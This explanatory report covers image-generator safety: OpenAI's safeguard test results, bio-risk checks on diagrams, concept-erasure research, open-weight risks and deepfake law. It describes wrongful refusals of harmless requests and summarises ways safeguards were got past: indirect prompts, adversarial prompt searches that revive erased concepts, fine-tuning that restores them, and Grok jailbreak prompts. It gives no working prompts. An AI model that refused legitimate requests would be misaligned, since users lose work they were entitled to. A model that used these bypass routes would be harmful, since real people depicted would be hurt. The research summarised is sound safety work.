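None of the differences in violating images shown is statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which is based only on prompts where two models had different outcomes and checks whether the split is more lopsided than coin tosses would give. There were few such prompts. The percentages for sexual prompts, for example, fit a set of 193, so the drop from 2.07% to 0.52% would be from four images to one. The strongest evidence this could give for a real difference is three prompts where only the older model failed and none where only the newer one did, and three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four.

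The table shows that blocking provides nearly all the protection against sexual prompts. For most other categories, the model usually drew something harmless, so there was much less for the checks to block.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a system card for Images 2.6, released in November, with its own safety evaluations. The September results may not hold for Images 2.6, since OpenAI says they apply only to the models, safeguards and prompts it tested. Also in November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects CSAM in images, with guidance on integrating it into a child-safety system.

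### What hostile prompts can't show

The 1% failure rate applies only to hostile prompts, not to all ChatGPT image requests. Most people ask for things like birthday cards and logos, and OpenAI warns that its test prompts don't represent ordinary use. Estimating the number of harmful images also requires knowing what share of requests are hostile, which OpenAI hasn't published. OpenAI reports 4 billion images a week. If one request in 10,000 were hostile and 1% of those succeeded, ChatGPT would produce about 4,000 violating images a week, or about 400,000 if one request in 100 were hostile.

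The test also treats each prompt as a separate attempt, while a determined user can try again. With a 0.87% chance of success each time, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once

$$1 - (1 - 0.0087)^{100} \approx 58\%$$

of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company may suspend the account first. On the other hand, people learn from refusals and adjust their wording, which a fixed list of prompts can't do.

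In June 2026, the British security company Mindgard said it had got ChatGPT to make sexualised and violent images from prompts that didn't directly ask for them. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced extra safeguards after the BBC published the story, and that Mindgard said it had since found other ways to get such images. These results show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often. Mindgard specialises in finding ways past AI safeguards, so its success is weak evidence of what an ordinary user could do.

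*A Safety Report*, an outside test of other companies' generators, gives safe rates of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on a benchmark called T2ISafety. These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's 99%, because the prompts and grading were different. Both models had the most trouble with violent and disturbing content. Nano Banana Pro tends to soften a request and draw a milder picture, much like OpenAI's thinking mode. Seedream either blocks a request or draws it, so when its filter fails, the image is often very disturbing. Softening requests therefore offers some protection even when the filters around a model fail.

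### Dangerous instructions in a picture

Developers of image generators have mostly worried about pictures that are harmful to look at. Now that generators can draw legible text, they can also produce a page of harmful instructions.

Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI tried prompts designed to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, including biological toxins. It then asked a bioweapons expert to assess the results. The expert judged a limited number of the images accurate enough that they might help a novice carry out a harmful task.

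OpenAI responded by treating the model as if it had "High" biological capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. A model reaches that level if it could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI adapted its biological safety rules for images and had the safety reasoning model apply them to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. It tested this check on 772 images in the risk category and says the check performed about as well as its equivalent for text, but gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate. Other models and human reviewers also look for patterns of misuse across conversations, and OpenAI can suspend the accounts involved.

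The company already had such protections for ChatGPT's written answers. But a text filter can't check a diagram unless something first converts it to text. Without a separate check on images, a user might use the image generator to get information that ChatGPT would refuse to give in writing.

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 differently. It gave the generator questions from its existing biology and cybersecurity evaluations for language models, told it to draw its working and final answer, and graded only the answer. Neither model reached the High level in either field, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

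That was sensible, because the later result doesn't overturn the earlier one. The September test measured whether a generator could work out answers to questions, while in the April test an expert judged whether its finished infographics were accurate. Image models are often poor at working things out. On *GenOlympiad*, GPT-Image-2.5 failed most tasks that depended on an unstated calculation until a language model rewrote the prompts. A generator that does badly on biology questions could still draw an accurate diagram if another model or the user supplied the content.

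### Removing a concept from the model

All the checks described so far work outside the generator. Developers can also change the generator's weights so that it no longer responds to a concept, which matters most for models that run without any checks.

In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues did this by running guidance in reverse. Instead of exaggerating a prompt's effect on the predicted noise, their method reverses it. It takes the predictions with and without the prompt from a frozen copy of the original model and computes a target on the opposite side:

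$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}}),$$

where "with" means with the name of the unwanted concept as the prompt, and $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity". At $\eta = 1$, the target is

$$0.2 - (0.5 - 0.2) = -0.1.$$

The team then trained the model to predict −0.1 for that prompt. After enough examples, the prompt steers images away from nudity. The method needs no new photographs, because the targets come from the original model. To remove an artist's style, the team changed only the cross-attention layers, which connect words to places in the image. For nudity, they changed the other layers so the effect would depend less on the prompt's wording.

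Editing a model's weights to remove a concept works fairly well on ordinary prompts but badly against someone trying to defeat it. In *To Generate or Not?* (2023), Yimeng Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion edited this way on 142 prompts likely to produce nudity. It produced nudity for 20% of them, and the rate rose to 76% when the researchers searched for altered prompts. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham and colleagues tested several removal methods and recovered supposedly erased concepts from all of them, without changing the edited weights.

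Concepts can be removed more thoroughly, but image quality falls somewhat. In 2024, several of the same researchers trained a model against such attacks while removing the concept (*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training*). In their comparison, attacks succeeded 21% of the time against this model and 73% of the time against the earlier method. The new model's FID, a measure of image quality on which lower is better, was about 19.3, compared with 16.7 for the original Stable Diffusion and 18.2 for the earlier method.

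A removed concept can also return without any attack. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar et al., 2024) found that training an edited model further on seemingly unrelated images could restore concepts that developers had removed. This is probably because removal mostly changes how the model reaches a concept and leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. People routinely train open-weight models further to add a style or a character, so some may undo a safeguard by accident.

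### When anyone can download the model

An open-weight generator runs on the user's own computer, so the developer can't see the prompts, refuse a request or suspend an account. Any checks the developer supplies are separate programs that the user can leave out, as with watermarks. Stable Diffusion originally came with a filter that compared each finished image with a short list of sensitive concepts. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) found that the filter covered sexual content but not violence or gore. Users could also turn it off.

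That leaves safeguards in the training data and the weights. Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX.2, says it filtered sexual content and known CSAM from the training data of its open models, then trained the models further to resist misuse. Filtering is harder to undo than the further training, because users can't recover what the model never learned and have to train it on their own images. But that takes little effort for a single subject, as the nearly 35,000 downloadable models of particular people show. Developers also can't recall a faulty model once people have saved copies.

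There is still a good case for publishing weights. Much of what the public knows about image generators comes from open models. Researchers needed them to find memorised photographs in Stable Diffusion, to trace where distilled models lose their variety, and to show that concept removal fails. Outsiders can do little of this with a model they reach only through a company's website. Open models also let people work without sending private pictures to a company or depending on its prices and content rules.

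Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that open models should be judged by how much risk they add to what people can already do with closed models and older tools. By that standard, the case for release varies with the harm. FLUX.2 [dev] failed almost all of *GenOlympiad*'s text tasks, so it probably adds little to the danger from detailed written instructions. But sexual images of real people need realism rather than accuracy, and open models have long been realistic enough to make them. Those older models will stay available whatever anyone does now, as supporters of release can point out, but a new model can still make such images more convincing and easier to produce. The argument supports releasing models whose developers have filtered the training data carefully, and is much weaker for other models.

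A hosted model can produce harmful images even though a company controls it. Grok ran on its developer's own servers, but X limited what Grok's public account could generate only after the account had posted millions of images.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

Every check can also stop a legitimate picture, such as a diagram of a breast examination for a nurse or a battlefield scene for a history teacher. The user loses time and may not learn which word or detail caused the refusal. If the system blocks a finished image, the company also loses the money it spent generating it.

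With so many requests, even a rare error affects many people. If OpenAI's checks wrongly blocked one harmless image in 1,000, they would block around 4 million harmless images a week. A stricter threshold would catch more violating images but also block more harmless ones. Because harmless requests vastly outnumber hostile ones, most of the extra refusals could fall on people who had done nothing wrong.

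*OVERT* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, measures wrongful refusals using 4,600 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, in nine categories, and 1,785 that are harmful. Wrongful refusals were widespread among the leading generators the team tested. Rewriting the prompts reduced refusals but often changed the prompts' meaning. Models that soften hostile requests may also change the meaning of harmless ones. If a teacher asks for a battlefield and the model misclassifies the request as gore, it may draw an empty field, and the teacher may not realise that a safeguard was responsible.

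OpenAI has tried to make its rules narrower. When it launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, wrote that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm. For example, it would allow pictures of adult public figures but let those people opt out. By 2026, OpenAI was also judging its safeguards more by how much harm an image was likely to cause than by whether it matched a forbidden category.

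Outsiders can't tell how well this has worked. OpenAI's 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's image generator reported scores both for avoiding unsafe images and for not refusing acceptable requests. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give detailed results only for hostile prompts, and a system that refused every request would get a perfect score on the share of violating images shown.

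## What does the law require of those who build and use image generators?

In the United States, publishing a realistic fake nude of a real person without consent is generally a federal crime, and platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain also punishes people who make such an image, even if they never show it to anyone. The duties of companies that supply generators are newer and less settled. The European Union requires them to mark the images their generators produce, and two American states are suing the maker of Grok under consumer-protection laws written long before image generators existed.

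### People who make or share images

In the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the US Congress made it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. The ban took effect when the president signed it on 19 May 2025. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors have to prove that:

- the person didn't consent to its publication
- the person hadn't voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
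- what it shows isn't a matter of public concern
- the publisher meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

If the image shows a child, publishing it is a crime if the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish a forgery can also be a crime. Publishing one carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison if it shows an adult and three if it shows a child.

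The Act's definitions leave out much of what happened on X. A forgery has to look authentic to a reasonable person, and an intimate image has to show nudity or something explicitly sexual. A fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini, which many users requested from Grok, would usually be legal under the Act, as would a fake nude that its maker keeps private.

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. A judge sentenced him to 15 years on 8 September. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that he had posted more than 700 images to a website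 dedicated to child sexual abuse, and had sent women threats along with fake sexual pictures of them. Most of the sentence must reflect his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children, so the case is a poor guide to the sentence someone would receive for publishing a single fake.

American law may be unable to prohibit everything that people make in private. On 25 August 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a charge against a man accused of possessing realistic generated images of child abuse. In the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026), Cole explains that the court relied on an old precedent protecting what people possess at home, and that the ruling doesn't cover images of real children. The man still faces charges of producing and distributing the images. The decision binds federal courts only in Illinois,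 Indiana and Wisconsin.

Britain is stricter about images of adults. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Sharing such images was already illegal. The British definition also includes some pictures of people in underwear, but it is less clear whether it covers bikinis. South Korea goes further, and since 2024 has punished people for knowingly possessing or watching sexual deepfakes.

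The argument for punishing creation is that the maker has already used another person's body as sexual material, and that a private file can leak. But police can rarely find such a file without searching someone's device. Grok's public account was an exception because every request came with a username.

### Platforms that host them

The Take It Down Act gave platforms a year, until 19 May 2026, to set up a way for people to report intimate images published without their consent. A platform must remove the image, and any identical copies it knows about, within 48 hours of a valid request. The requirements cover both real photographs and generated images.

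The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces the duty. In May, the FTC reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the deadline and opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply. It then warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools that they could face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, though it noted that its letter wasn't a formal finding that they had broken the law.

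Those warnings also show a limit of the Act. The FTC objected that the nudify companies had no process for removing images, not that they sold a tool for making them. A company could apparently satisfy the removal rules by adding a complaint form and still charge customers to undress women in photographs.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks that their services create, even before anyone complains. Fontana and colleagues note that the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in January 2026, citing the risk of manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material from Grok's integration into the platform. Opening an investigation doesn't mean that the Commission has found a violation. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

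Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also opened an investigation of X in January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. But Ofcom soon explained that it couldn't investigate images made with the separate Grok app, because the Act covers chatbots only in some circumstances. The Act regulates the sharing of content between users, so it doesn't easily apply to a service that makes pictures for one person at a time.

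### Would platforms remove too much?

The strict deadline worries free-speech advocates. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that these images do serious harm, disproportionately to women, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Someone might falsely report a news photograph, a work of art or consensual adult material, and a platform that must decide within 48 hours may simply delete it.

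The penalties do encourage this. Suppose a platform thinks there is only a 1% chance that a reported image is covered by the Act. If wrongly keeping it counted as one violation at the maximum penalty, the expected cost would be

$$0.01 \times \$53{,}088 \approx \$531,$$

which is far more than almost any single post is worth to a platform. Removing a lawful image in good faith costs nothing, because the Act protects platforms from being sued for it. The Act also doesn't require them to hear from the person who posted the image.

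Supporters reply that delay hurts victims most, since other people can copy an image many times in two days. *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*, published by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American child-protection organisation, reports that the organisation and people harmed by such forgeries backed the act. A request must also include a signature and a statement of good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. Voluntary systems had worked badly. In the 2024 audit of X, for example, only copyright complaints got images removed.

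That audit is a strong argument for a legal duty, since it suggests that platforms act when the law gives them a reason to, but it doesn't show that the duty needs to be this one-sided. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline and add a quick appeal for the person who posted the image and penalties for knowingly false reports. The FTC could also require platforms to publish how many images they remove and later restore, which would show whether the critics are right.

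### Companies that supply the generator

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI) over Grok. Both states rely on consumer-protection law, arguing that the companies misled the public by presenting Grok and X as safer than they were. Oregon also accuses them of hiding known risks and of "unconscionable" practices, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*.

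Consumer-protection law has the advantage of applying to what the companies themselves said and built. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but it is less clear whether that protection covers a picture made by the company's own model. Consumer-protection law also lets a state sue on behalf of the public, so victims don't each have to bring a case.

The states allege that Grok lacked industry-standard safeguards, such as adequate testing before release and filters on prompts and images. Virginia also cites Grok's published instructions, which told it to "assume good intent" and that words like "teenage" don't necessarily mean someone is underage, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). The states contrast these alleged failings with X's claims of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and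 its January announcement that it had stopped Grok's account from undressing real people, although the separate app and website still could.

Oregon's complaint includes figures on reports to the CyberTipline, the American service for reporting suspected child exploitation. Silverman writes that reports from xAI and X rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that Grok made more abusive images, because the total isn't limited to Grok's images and a company that starts looking harder for abuse will also report more of it. A more damaging allegation, if true, is that fewer than a tenth of the more than 135,000 reports that xAI submitted from 2025 onwards were initially usable, because the rest lacked information that investigators needed.

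A spokesperson for SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that people who made this material had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked hard to get around the safeguards. The company says it promptly tightened its protections and that classifiers now check every prompt and image.

This answer is more convincing for some images than for others. Users did trade "jailbreak" prompts to get past Grok's limits, as Virginia's own complaint describes. But many of the January images came from plain public requests to put someone in a bikini, which Grok fulfilled. The company's statement is about "explicit" images, so the company may not regard the bikini images as failures. The courts will have to decide what the companies promised, whether a reasonable consumer would have understood the promise to cover such pictures, and whether the companies knew the promise was false.

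Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations to be proven at trial. The Attorney General of Virginia's *Recent Press Releases* (2026) says the suit seeks justice for "millions of Virginians" with accounts on X. If a court counted one violation for each of a million people, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that both states also want court orders to end the practices and make the companies give up illegal profits. The courts have not yet decided any of these claims.

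Other American officials had already acted. In January, 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI do more, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. California sent a cease-and-desist letter and Arizona opened an investigation, according to State AG Report's *AGs Step Up AI Accountability*. The City of Baltimore filed its *Complaint* (2026) in March under a local consumer-protection ordinance.

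xAI has also gone to court against a user. When Ashley St. Clair sued in New York over Grok's sexual images of her, the company sued her in Texas. It argued that the terms of service she had accepted required her to bring any dispute there. That case is about where she can sue, and wouldn't settle whether xAI is responsible for the images.

### Marking images and banning tools

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark the images in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that they are artificial. The marking must be as robust and reliable as is technically feasible. Open-source generators aren't exempt, although their users can remove the marking step. Anyone who uses a generator professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire. This duty doesn't cover people who make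 fakes for personal reasons, so the Act doesn't require a teenager to label a fake picture of a classmate.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states had agreed on amendments that gave generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marking. The same agreement included a ban on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers tools built for that purpose and also systems sold without reasonable safeguards against it, so it could reach a general-purpose generator like Grok as well as a nudify app. The agreed date for complying with the ban was also 2 December, which leaves no time yet for evidence of its effect. (*It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study from the month before the agreement, expected a delay until at least December 2027.)

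The term "reasonable safeguards" will be the hard part to interpret. OpenAI's checks still let through about one violating image per 100 hostile prompts, so a standard of zero failures would exclude every capable generator. A regulator could instead compare a company's safeguards with those of its competitors, as Virginia and Oregon do in their complaints.

Britain has concentrated on tools made for abuse. In its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, the government proposed making it a crime to possess or supply an AI tool designed to generate child abuse images. It later announced a ban on nudification tools and a scheme for testing ordinary models. A researcher who checks whether a model can produce child abuse images may commit a crime if it does, so the scheme would let approved developers and child-protection organisations run these tests legally before a model is released.

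Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026, and the Philippines followed a few days later. All three had restored access by early February, after assurances from the company. X announced its broader restrictions on 14 January. The first two bans may have contributed to that decision, but it is impossible to say how much, because Ofcom had also opened its investigation two days earlier.

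### Have the laws reduced abuse?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined whether the Take It Down Act affected three forums where people share or request fake sexual images. Their starting point was 28 April 2025, when the House of Representatives passed the bill and it was almost certain to become law. The large forum Mr. Deepfakes shut down a week later, so the study measures the combined effect of both events.

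To estimate what would have happened without the law or the shutdown, they used other pornographic sections of the same forums. They weighted those sections so that their combined activity closely matched the deepfake section's activity before April. If activity in the deepfake section then fell below that of the weighted mixture, the law or the shutdown might have discouraged people.

| Forum and section | What they counted | Average weekly difference from the estimate | p-value |
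|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

The p-values come from repeating the analysis on each of the other sections as if it had been the one affected. On Website A, the deepfake section departed from its estimate more than any of the 26 others, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037. 4chan had only ten sections to compare, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.100, and that result is less certain than the size of the increase suggests.

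Activity therefore rose in five of the seven comparisons and didn't clearly change in the other two. This is good evidence that the prospect of a federal law didn't deter people from using these forums, but much weaker evidence that it caused the increase. Some of the new activity probably came from former users of Mr. Deepfakes, and the study couldn't measure total activity across all websites. Better and cheaper generators could also have made deepfake sections grow faster than other pornography even without a law. On Website A, the increase began in mid-March, well before the House vote, and 4chan had only just come back online after an 11-day outage.

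The data also end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove anything and a year before the first offender was sentenced. Later enforcement may deter more people, but the law will be difficult to enforce against these forums. Website A has no formal process for removing content, and its domain and hosting records point to Belize. Posts on 4chan usually disappear within days, so a removal request may arrive too late to matter. Of 1,000 opening posts the researchers sampled from its requests section, 86.1% asked for a fake sexual image, often of a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate.

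The people who ask for such images seem to understand the gap in the law. *It Takes a Forum* found users discussing how the Take It Down Act covers platforms and people who share images, but not those who request them, promote the tools or teach others to use them. Britain's offence of requesting an image would cover some of these people, if the police could identify them.

The law may have affected businesses more than users. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that Civitai, which hosted many of the downloadable models of real people, tightened its policies as the bill advanced. Mr. Deepfakes closed after losing a critical service provider, although nobody has confirmed that the bill was the reason. Companies with customers, banks and a legal address have more to lose than an anonymous forum user, which is an argument for placing more of the duty on those who supply the tools.
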